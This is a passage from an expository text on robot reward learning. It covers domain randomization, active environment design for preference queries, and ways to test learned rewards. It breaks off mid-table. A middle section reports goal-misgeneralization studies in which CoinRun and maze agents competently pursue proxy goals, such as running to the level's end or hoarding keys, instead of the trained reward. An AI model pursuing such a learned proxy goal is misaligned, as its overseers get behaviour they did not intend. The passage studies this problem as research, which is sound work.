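Suppose a real mug slips at any speed above 0.6. The reward is the robot's speed if the mug arrives and −1 if it slips. The program draws the slipping speed uniformly from a range, and the policy has no memory, so it learns the single speed with the highest average reward.

| Slipping speeds in training | Learned speed | Reward with the real mug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 | −1 |
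| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the narrowest range, the robot drops the real mug. With the range from 0.1 to 1.0, it is overcautious, because moving at 0.2 would drop one simulated mug in nine and lower the average reward from 0.1 to 0.07. The widest range includes mugs that slip at almost any speed, so the best policy is to stay still. A policy with memory could do better with the three wider ranges if it could test its grip without dropping the mug.

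Very wide ranges can also slow learning or even prevent it. In Akkaya and colleagues' block task, policies took longer to learn when the ranges were wide from the start. The team suspects that on a hard enough task, a policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

A wide range can also leave a shortcut if the best action is the same throughout it. In the laptop example, the robot chooses between paths at x = 0.2 and x = 0.7, and the true reward is the mug's distance from the laptop. If the program places the laptop anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the left path is always better, so a policy that always goes left gets a perfect score. Extending the range up to 2.5 doesn't change this. Extending it down to 0 puts the laptop to the left of 0.45 in 30% of runs, where the left path is worse.

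*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares training on wide ranges of values with measuring the values first, using a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were unknown to the learner. Scores were negative, and higher was better. A policy trained on the wrong mass and length scored −771, and one trained on a wide range that included the true values scored −749. A policy trained on values estimated from ten measurement runs scored −344. Adding a wide range around the estimate made the results worse.

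The setup favored measurement, because the simulator was correct in every other respect. Real robots have play in their gears and delays that adjusting two numbers can't reproduce. Rizvi and Tomar also say that the policies trained on wide ranges may have needed more training, and they don't mention giving any policy a memory.

Researchers still choose many ranges by judgment. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains mobile robots for kitchens, rotates the camera by up to 5 degrees, draws static friction from 0.7 to 1.0 and varies the strength of the motor controller with a standard deviation of 10%. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and says its authors did not tune the ranges extensively. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) also uses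 fixed ranges, though it describes methods that update the simulator with real-world data as the most advanced alternatives.

### Which variations help on a real robot

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, varied one factor at a time and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. They used 100 simulated demonstrations per task to train a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. The table shows the model's average real-world success over five tasks, including stacking bowls and ringing a bell.

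| Varied in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background and table texture | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The two spatial factors helped most. When the camera moves, the mug appears elsewhere in the image but the robot must still reach to the same place, so it needs to learn an invariance. When the table height changes, as in Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the robot must move differently. Varying the table height, which was the most useful variation, therefore taught the policy to respond to a change rather than ignore it.

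Changing the background or the camera position at every step, instead of once per run, raised success by about 6 percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning made a larger difference in a separate comparison. A model trained only on demonstrations succeeded 5.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%.

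*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use software tools, by training them with noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can handle new levels. A program generates the levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

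Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

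The team calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward was correct here, but in training "move right" and "get the coin" required the same behavior, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so success rates can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

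Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level during testing.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, the part of the learning program that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They were highest just before the end wall, so the team made this wall passable. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped just before the wall, but the trained agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different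 wrong goals from the same correct reward.

### Variations nobody thought of

The layouts, enemies and obstacles in CoinRun varied across 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Randomization removes only the correlations that the designer thinks to break. ADR has the same limitation because it adjusts the ranges of parameters that people chose.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows how easily a designer can miss a feature that needs to be randomized. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so it could not rely on position. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so the agent had no way to learn whether the designer meant the color or the shape.

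In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key. To prevent this, the designer would have had to think of varying the ratio of keys to chests.

### When revealing levels are rare

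Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why including a few levels that distinguish the true goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in only 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, the agent could end up with either goal. Their theorem shows that the agent could learn the wrong goal in such cases, not that it will.

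They tested this in three maze games, two of them close to Langosco and colleagues' games. With ordinary domain randomization, agents needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two games and 1% in the third. In CoinRun, agents needed 2% or less, so no share seems safe in general. Searching for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return usually reduced the share needed. But in the game with keys and chests, one version of this search did worse than ordinary randomization because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

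These experiments gave the agent the correct reward in every level, including the revealing ones. A robot that learns its reward from people may learn the wrong one. If it has learned "stay left", moving the laptop during policy training only produces a robot that stays left wherever the laptop is. So the designer also has to vary the laptop's position in the scenes that people compare.

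## Generating environments that expose a missing reward feature

A designer who suspects that the laptop matters can move it. One who hasn't thought of the laptop needs another way to find the scenes where a learned reward goes wrong, and an algorithm can search for them:

1. Keep several candidate rewards that all fit the evidence so far.
2. Look for an edge-case environment, meaning one in which the candidates recommend different behavior.
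3. Show it to a person, who compares two behaviors there, demonstrates the task or revises a written reward.
4. Lower the probability of candidates that fit the answer badly, and repeat.

This resembles the active choice of triplets, except that the algorithm chooses the scene as well as the question.

### Two candidate rewards and two cells of lava

Suppose a robot on a grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step. One candidate reward also subtracts 10 for each lava cell the robot crosses, and the other has no lava penalty.

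| Path | Reward if lava costs 10 | Reward if lava costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 4 steps, 2 lava cells | 1 − 0.4 − 20 = −19.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Long: 8 steps, no lava | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

The first candidate ranks the long path higher, and the second ranks the short path higher. If the two lava cells were dirt, both candidates would give the paths scores of 0.6 and 0.2, so no answer could distinguish the candidates.

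Suppose the candidates start out equally likely and the person answers as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the person prefers the short path, the robot can practically rule out a lava penalty of 10, because someone whose reward included that penalty would choose the short path only about once in 300 million times. If the person prefers the long path, the probability that the penalty is 10 rises only to 71%, because the long path is just 0.4 worse for somebody who doesn't mind lava, and that person would still pick it 40% of the time.

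A longer detour makes a better question, up to a point.

| Length of the path without lava | Expected information from one answer |
|---|---|
| 8 steps, and the short path has no lava either | 0 bits |
| 8 steps | 0.39 bits |
| 20 steps | 0.65 bits |
| 40 steps | 0.91 bits |
| 104 steps | 1.00 bits |
| 200 steps | 0.39 bits |

A 200-step path is nearly as bad as the lava, so even a person who hates lava finds the choice difficult. The algorithm therefore has to find a scene that has lava in it and the right amount of conflict between avoiding lava and keeping the path short.

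### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, gave a statistical reason for keeping several candidate rewards even when an engineer has written one down. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior in her lava-free tests as the one she wrote, so the written reward is evidence of what she wants only in the environments she had in mind.

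Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, M̃ her training environment, and w a candidate for the weights she intended. The probability of w given what she wrote is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ lists the average feature totals, such as steps and grass cells, on the paths a robot would take in M̃ if it optimized w̃, so w·φ̃ measures how good those paths are if w is right. β measures how carefully Alice chose, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate would look likely just because it gave all paths high scores.

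If M̃ contains no lava, the lava total is 0 for every reward Alice could have written. Both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w) then multiply the lava weight by 0, so the reward she writes doesn't change its probability.

Computing Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what the robot would do with each possible written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it with a sample of rewards. They also tried treating the behavior that w̃ produces as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

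Their robot then drew several sets of weights from this distribution and planned for the worst one. In the lava example, it would take the long path. A robot that maximized its average reward would also take the long path unless it put the chance that lava is harmful below 2%.

In simulated grid worlds where lava made up 5% of the test maps, this approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally. The team also tested a spurious correlation, using two sensors that agreed about every cell in training. In testing, some lava cells registered as the goal on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the goal that both sensors identified. A program supplied the written rewards, so the experiments don't show how well the formula describes human designers.

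Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) presented a way to choose them.

### Edge cases for a driving reward

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had the robot propose the next environment for which the designer writes a reward. Their program samples environments and picks the one where the designer's new reward should most reduce the entropy of the robot's belief about the true reward weights. Tamuz and colleagues chose triplet questions by the same rule.

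In the simulated task, a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward combined six features, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars, and the environments differed in where the cars and cones started. With simulated designers, this method led to better driving in new environments than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Crowded roads were probably less useful because earlier rewards had dealt with most of the problems they cause. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

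Fourteen robotics experts from the team's own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so the team counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The chosen environments led to rewards with the fewest violations on average. However, in the environments the experts rated most highly as edge cases, the car often broke none of the seven rules but narrowly missed another vehicle, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked these cases.

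Rewriting one reward to suit a growing list of environments is hard. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports that designers found it easier and got better results when they wrote a separate reward for each environment and a program combined them. He and Dragan's method supports both approaches. Its main bottleneck is computation, since the program must plan a drive for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With 500 rewards and 200 environments, that is 100,000 plans per question.

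### Environments for demonstrations

People who can't write a reward may still be able to demonstrate the task. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a method that chooses environments for demonstrations by regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the true reward. For each environment, the method finds the policy with the lowest average regret over the candidate rewards. It then picks the environment where this lowest average is highest.

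In the lava example with an 8-step detour, the long path loses nothing if lava is harmful and 0.4 if it isn't, for an average of 0.2. The short path loses 19.6 if lava is harmful and nothing if it isn't, for an average of 9.8, so the lowest average regret is 0.2. With a 104-step detour, each path loses 10 under one candidate and nothing under the other, so the lowest average regret is 5. Without lava, the lowest average regret is 0.

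The 104-step detour is best here by both information and regret, but the two measures can give different results. A disagreement that would never affect a good policy adds no regret, however uncertain the robot is about it. Using regret also steers the search away from impossible environments, because all policies do equally well there.

The team's first experiment used a maze with three goals, some lava, and walls that the algorithm could move. In a fixed maze, an expert always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations never reveal the other two. By blocking the routes to goals it had already identified, the algorithm found all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes with two demonstrations each. Randomly placed walls failed to reveal all the goals and sometimes made the maze unsolvable, which wasted the expert's time.

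In a second set of experiments, each method learned a reward from 50 demonstrations. The team then trained new policies on that reward in ten unfamiliar environments. The table shows the policies' average scores and standard errors, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
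| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

These results are better evidence for using several environments than for choosing them carefully. In the continuous maze, more demonstrations in a single environment brought no significant improvement. None of the differences between chosen and random environments reaches two standard errors. The robot tasks varied only gravity and body measurements, and almost any variation in these may be enough. Careful choice should matter more when a feature stays hidden in most environments, as the distant goals did in the first maze.

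### Four ways to synthesize a question

A search can also generate new behavior for a user to evaluate. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that first learns a generative model of the environment from recordings of random actions. It then synthesizes trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction determines the reward.

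Each trajectory τ maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the generative model considers the trajectory and λ sets how realistic it must be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

- **Uncertainty** is high where the networks disagree. If one network puts the chance that a state is unsafe at 90% and another at 10%, a label will prove one of them wrong. If both put it at 50%, this score is zero.
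- **High predicted reward** finds behavior that the reward model overrates.
- **Low predicted reward** collects examples of unsafe behavior, which are otherwise rare in the data.
- **Novelty** is high for trajectories unlike those the user has already labeled.

In a navigation task, the agent started near the goal in training but near a trap in testing. Two comparison methods could ask only about behavior they had carried out in the training environment, so they never found the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognized every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. An early question of the second kind also exposed a mistake in the model, which had rated going past the goal in the same direction even higher than stopping there.

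Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a sanity check, and it strongly favored their method. ReQueST could ask about any position on the map, whether or not the agent could reach it. In navigation and handwritten-digit recognition, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse, when the test conditions matched those in training. It did beat them under matching conditions in a car-racing game, mostly because it asked about more varied situations, including unsafe ones. All the users in these experiments were simulated by programs.

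How much each criterion helped depended on the task. Leaving out uncertainty hurt performance in navigation and digit recognition, while leaving out low predicted reward hurt most in the racing game. Novelty helped at first in digit recognition but later produced repetitive questions. In the racing game, the novel behavior was a car standing still.

Realism was also a problem in the racing game. Trajectories optimized without enough constraints became incomprehensible, even with a high λ. The team had to start each trajectory from a real recorded state, and got the best results by also requiring every later state to follow from the model's predictions. Meaningless images are a bigger problem when a person labels them than when a program does so by formula, because the person might guess and the reward model would learn from the guess.

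### Designing the scene and the comparison together

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) introduced CRED, which searches for an environment and a pair of trajectories together. For each environment, it compares the best trajectories for several candidate rewards and finds the pair that would make the most informative question. An outer search uses these results to decide which environment to try next.

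*CRED*, the 2026 version, tests the method on a lunar lander with changing wind, a robot carrying coffee over a table of movable objects, and a delivery robot on streets with changeable surfaces. With simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. Keeping the environment fixed lowered final accuracy or slowed learning. Random environments generally did worse than chosen ones, although random movements in random environments were competitive for the delivery robot.

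The authors then asked 25 people six questions per task. The table shows the median correlation with the reward that the instructions described.

| Method | Coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the average estimated reward | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages here were significant except the one over random movements in the coffee task. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier and less mentally demanding. Its pairs probably looked more purposeful because each trajectory was the best one for some plausible preference, while random movements often had no visible purpose.

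Some of the most recent work starts from what earlier teaching left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* detects this from how much a feature varies between demonstrations. If someone carries a mug past a laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimeters, the variance is 1, and the person was probably controlling the distance. If the distances are 10, 30 and 50 centimeters, the variance is 400, and the person either didn't care or wasn't paying attention. The robot simulates many rewards to learn how much variance to expect in each case. But if the scene keeps a feature nearly constant, it will vary little whether or not the person cares about it, so the robot may have to change the scene to find out.

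*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, uses this diagnosis to choose preference queries. The robot keeps its estimated weights for well-taught features, treats every possible weight as equally plausible for underspecified features, and sets the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so an ordinary search for informative questions picks trajectories that differ in them.

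Compared with standard active learning, this improved the reward of the selected behavior in simulation by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions about a robot carrying a utensil near a person and a stove. In a study with 12 people, both the adjusted starting belief and an explanation naming the unclear feature improved the learned reward (p < .001 for each), and the two worked better together.

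In simulations with one underspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward then got worse because they contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the feature.

This method chooses trajectories within a fixed scene, so it could complement CRED's search for environments. If the robot is unsure only about the laptop, for example, a search could place the laptop where avoiding it requires a detour of the right length.

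Answering questions also seems physically easier than demonstrating. Participants who answered preference queries rated their physical demand at 3.8, versus 31.7 for a separate group who guided a robot arm by hand. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 versus 24.2, wasn't significant. Even a perfectly chosen question requires someone to watch two movements and think about them.

### When no candidate includes the feature

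A search for disagreement among candidates can't discover a feature missing from all of them. The user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* gave the robot exact labels for which features were well taught, underspecified or irrelevant. CRED's coffee robot also started with a list of the objects that might matter.

Suppose the lava robot represents only the goal and the number of steps, so all its candidate rewards have the form 1 − c × steps. Changing a cell from dirt to lava doesn't change any candidate's score or the expected information, so the search doesn't favor adding lava.

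If a lava scene comes up anyway, the answer can make the reward worse. If a person prefers the 8-step path to the 4-step path across lava, the robot's reward would imply that 1 − 8c exceeds 1 − 4c, which requires c to be negative. Training would therefore lower c, as though the person preferred longer paths. Comparisons on plain dirt would contradict this. The robot could tell from the resulting poor fit that something is missing, but not what, and asking the same kind of question again would only add to the contradiction.

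Random environments are one remedy, because they can include lava even when the robot has no reason to look for it. They can take a lot of questions, though. If 1% of random scenes contain lava in a place that matters, 50 scenes have a 39% chance of including at least one of these, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Searching for novelty may be faster if the robot's measure of novelty responds to lava. ReQueST measures novelty using a learned summary of each state, and if that summary doesn't distinguish lava from dirt, a lava scene won't count as new.

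The generator must also be able to produce the missing feature. In ReQueST's digit experiment, the user's first labels covered only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. The generative model could still produce the missing digits because it had trained on images of all ten. By contrast, a simulator that can only rearrange seven known objects cannot add an eighth.

A broader representation addresses the problem more directly. In a harder version of the grid world, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each cell but no lava feature. Some rewards computed from these measurements fit the training data and also penalized lava, so the cautious robot avoided lava. The method did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as grass, dirt or goal, partly because the classifier could label lava as the goal.

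Raw inputs don't guarantee success either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would match the true reward. A neural network could represent a more complicated reward, but several networks trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut. ReQueST's networks differ only in their random starting points, so if they all learned "stay left", their disagreement would be low where they were wrong. A broader set of candidate rewards also takes more questions to narrow down.

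People don't need to know which features a robot uses to see that it is heading for lava, so they can notice a problem that it has no feature for, as He and Dragan's experts did with the near misses. It would therefore make sense to reserve some questions for random scenes, show what the robot would do there, and let people object in their own words as well as choose between two options.

The designer can then add the missing feature, and the robot can recompute its beliefs from all the earlier rewards with that feature included, using a method described by He and Dragan. If none of the earlier environments contained lava, those rewards still provide no information about lava's weight, so the designer also has to write a reward for an environment that contains it.

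## Testing for transfer and for reliance on irrelevant features

After training a reward on people's answers, a designer needs to know whether the reward depends on the right features and whether its representation will be useful for later tasks. No single test answers both questions, and each test has a weakness that another can make up for.

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
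| Probes | Which features a simple model can recover from the representation | The reward may not use those features |
| Irrelevant edits | How often a change that shouldn't matter alters a ranking | A reward that never changes passes |
| Relevant edits | How often the reward misses a change that should matter | A reward can pass and still use spurious features |
| Preference accuracy for new people and tasks | Whether the representation transfers | It covers only recorded behavior |
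| Return of the optimized policy under the true reward | Whether the reward leads to good behavior | It depends on the policy search and the environment |

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model, often a linear formula, that a researcher trains to predict a feature from a frozen representation. SIRL's feature prediction error comes from a linear probe that Bobu and colleagues trained separately from the reward network, so the probe's weights have no connection with the reward network's.

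Suppose a representation has two outputs, the distance to the laptop u and the height of the robot's elbow e, and the learned reward is 2u + 0e. A probe can recover the elbow's height perfectly, but raising the elbow never changes the reward. Finding a spurious feature with a probe therefore shows only that future rewards learned from this representation might rely on it. To find out whether the current reward uses the feature, the designer has to change only that feature and compare the rewards before and after.

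A linear probe can also miss a feature that the reward uses. In GridRobot, one of the true features is the size of the final angle, where the angle runs from −90° to 90° in steps of 30°. If the representation stored only the signed angle, a linear probe for its size would do no better than guessing the average, because −60° and 60° have the same size. A reward network with hidden layers could still compute the size from the signed angle. A more flexible probe would find the feature too, but a flexible enough probe can compute almost anything from the raw input. Running the same probe on an untrained network, as Bobu and colleagues did, shows how much the training contributed.

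Probing results also depend on which scenes are used. If the laptop is in the same place in every scene, a probe can recover "distance to the laptop" from a representation that stores only the mug's position.

### Counting errors in both directions

For an irrelevant edit, the designer takes two trajectories that the reward has ranked and changes something in one that shouldn't matter, such as the color of the table. The designer then checks whether the ranking flips. For a relevant edit, the designer changes something that should matter, such as the laptop's position, and asks people which version is better. The reward doesn't capture the change if it doesn't give the version they prefer a higher score.

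Suppose a designer makes 200 edits of each kind and also tests a reward that gives every trajectory the same score.

| Reward | Flips in 200 irrelevant edits | Missed changes in 200 relevant edits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 30 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
| Constant reward | 0 (0%) | 200 (100%) |

The constant reward is useless but makes no errors on irrelevant edits, so the designer needs both tests and should report the two rates separately. Combining them can make the constant reward look better than the learned one. With 900 irrelevant and 100 relevant edits, the learned reward would make 135 + 20 = 155 errors and the constant reward only 100.

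With 200 edits, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for the 15% and 2.8 for the 20%. A second reward with an 18% flip rate might therefore be as good as the first. The uncertainty is larger if the 200 edits come from a few scenes.

Counting flips also misses changes too small to reverse a ranking. If editing an irrelevant feature reduces one trajectory's lead from 3.0 to 0.2, the ranking stays the same, even though most of the lead depended on that feature. The average change in the lead, which Liu and colleagues calculate in DynaCF alongside flips, includes these smaller changes. Doubling a reward doubles this average without changing any ranking, so a designer comparing several rewards should first divide each by its standard deviation over the same trajectories.

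Which item the designer edits also matters. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point for bullet points. Adding them to both answers raises both scores by 1 and leaves the gap unchanged, so the test misses the bias unless only one answer is edited. Liu and colleagues edit only the preferred answer and acknowledge that the rejected one may also contain misleading cues, so a thorough test would edit each in turn.

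An edit meant to remove an irrelevant cue may also change useful content, which makes a good reward look bad, or it may fail to remove the cue, which makes a bad reward look good. Checking a sample of edits by hand gives a rough idea of how common both problems are, but it doesn't help with features that nobody thought to edit.

### New people, new tasks and a new policy

To measure transfer, the designer has to hold out whole people or whole tasks, as Bobu and colleagues did, and not just some of each person's answers. An average can hide a person for whom the representation doesn't work. If a reward is right 90% of the time for nine people and 50% of the time for the tenth, the average is still 86%, so the lowest score is worth reporting too.

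High accuracy doesn't guarantee good behavior, as the feeding robot showed, and increasing accuracy doesn't necessarily improve behavior. Tien and colleagues also ran tests in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land.

| Comparisons used in training | Test pairs ranked correctly | Average true return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 92.1% | −5,496 |
| 7,140 | 93.7% | −6,272 |
| 52,326 | 94.3% | −747 |

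A policy trained on the true reward earned 179. A designer could not have told from the accuracy column that the second reward was worse than the first, or that all three were very poor.

The most direct test is to train a new policy on the frozen learned reward and measure its return under the true reward. A simulator can supply the true reward, but with a real robot, people have to judge the behavior. A high return is evidence only about the search and environment used in the test. A weak search may not find behavior that the learned reward scores too highly, and a policy of staying left earns a full true return as long as the laptop is on the right. If the return is low, the learned reward could still be correct, because the search may have failed or, as in CoinRun, the policy may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

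Tien and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require the true reward. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those of the new policy, and used it to estimate how far apart the two sets were. In Feeding, occasional mistakes in the preference answers raised this estimate from 4.7 to 13.2, which suggests that the policy had reached states and actions unlike those in the training data. In Reacher with the largest dataset, mistakes lowered it slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7. A large estimate is a reason to inspect the policy, but the reward may be flawed even when the estimate is small.

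### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is available, a designer can also directly compare it with the learned reward. Tien and colleagues used EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a 2020 measure meant to predict a policy's performance without training the policy.

The designer first chooses a coverage distribution, which is the set of states and actions on which to compare the rewards. EPIC then removes differences that affect when a reward arrives but not which policy is best. For example, one reward might pay everything when the mug arrives, and another might pay in installments as the mug gets closer. Finally, EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

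distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and timing, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The coverage distribution can determine the result. Suppose the true reward is the mug's distance from the laptop, the learned reward is "stay left", and the mug's positions are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1.

| Laptop's position in the scenes | Correlation | EPIC distance |
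|---|---|---|
| Always x = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 in half of them, x = 0 in the other half | 0 | 0.71 |
| Always x = 0 | −1 | 1 |

Tien and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They measured how far each learned reward was from the true reward, first on the data used for reward learning and then on the data from policy training.

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
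|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Trained on error-free answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Trained on answers with mistakes | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some relevant features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network and the answers with mistakes both look better than their alternatives on the reward-learning data, but worse on the policy-training data. The reward with hidden features scored much worse under EPIC on either set, so EPIC can detect a large error without the policy's data. To detect subtler errors, the designer has to include the states that a policy will reach. Finding those states usually means training the policy, which EPIC was supposed to make unnecessary.

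EPIC improves on preference accuracy by accounting for how much better one option is, not only which is better. It can also compare two learned rewards when no true reward is available. However, a small distance between them is only weak evidence that either is correct, because both may rely on the same shortcut.

### Do representations that match people's transfer better?

Similarity judgments are meant to produce representations that transfer, and vision researchers have tested this with far more models and data than robotics researchers have. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They define alignment as how closely the similarities a model assigns match people's judgments. Few-shot learning means learning new categories from a few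 labeled examples of each.

Their theory predicts that models with either high or low alignment should learn from fewer examples than models in between. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering triplet queries, and a student who interprets the answers using its own representation. If the two disagree on a share ε of all triplets, each answer conveys at most

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

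bits of information. The student then needs 1/C times as many answers as one who always agrees with the teacher. That is 1.9 times as many when they disagree on 10% of triplets, and 8.4 times as many when they disagree on 30%. At 50%, the answers are useless. Beyond that the number falls again, because a student who knows that it disagrees 90% of the time can simply reverse every answer.

The experiments produced this U shape. The most aligned models were best at few-shot learning on everyday photographs, and those with near-average alignment were worst. The table shows the same pattern for accuracy on unusual images.

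| Test images | Five most aligned models | Five models nearest the average | Five least aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most image models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The theory probably doesn't explain the left side of the U, though. It requires a student who disagrees with the teacher more than half the time, but ordinary image models usually agree with people more often than chance. A simpler explanation is that the BEiT models all had very low alignment and good few-shot performance, so the left side may partly reflect whatever else makes them good at few-shot learning.

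The same caution applies to the right side of the U. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected their correlations for accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset used to train the models. But training first on a larger version of ImageNet seemed to improve both alignment and few-shot learning, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. Alignment, measured as squared distance from the average to capture the U, predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used in the similarity judgments.

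### Changing a representation to match people's

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's representation and measuring the effect. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues did this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), using the odd-one-out answers from THINGS. They kept the image network fixed and learned a linear transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, that made similarities between the transformed outputs predict people's answers.

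They compared two versions. The naive version fits the answers and only keeps the weights small. The other, called gLocal, minimizes

(1 − α) × misfit to people's answers + α × change in local similarities + λ × distance of W from a multiple of the identity

The second term discourages changing which ImageNet images are close together, and the third keeps the transformation close to a simple rescaling. The table shows results for one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

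| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out answers predicted | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
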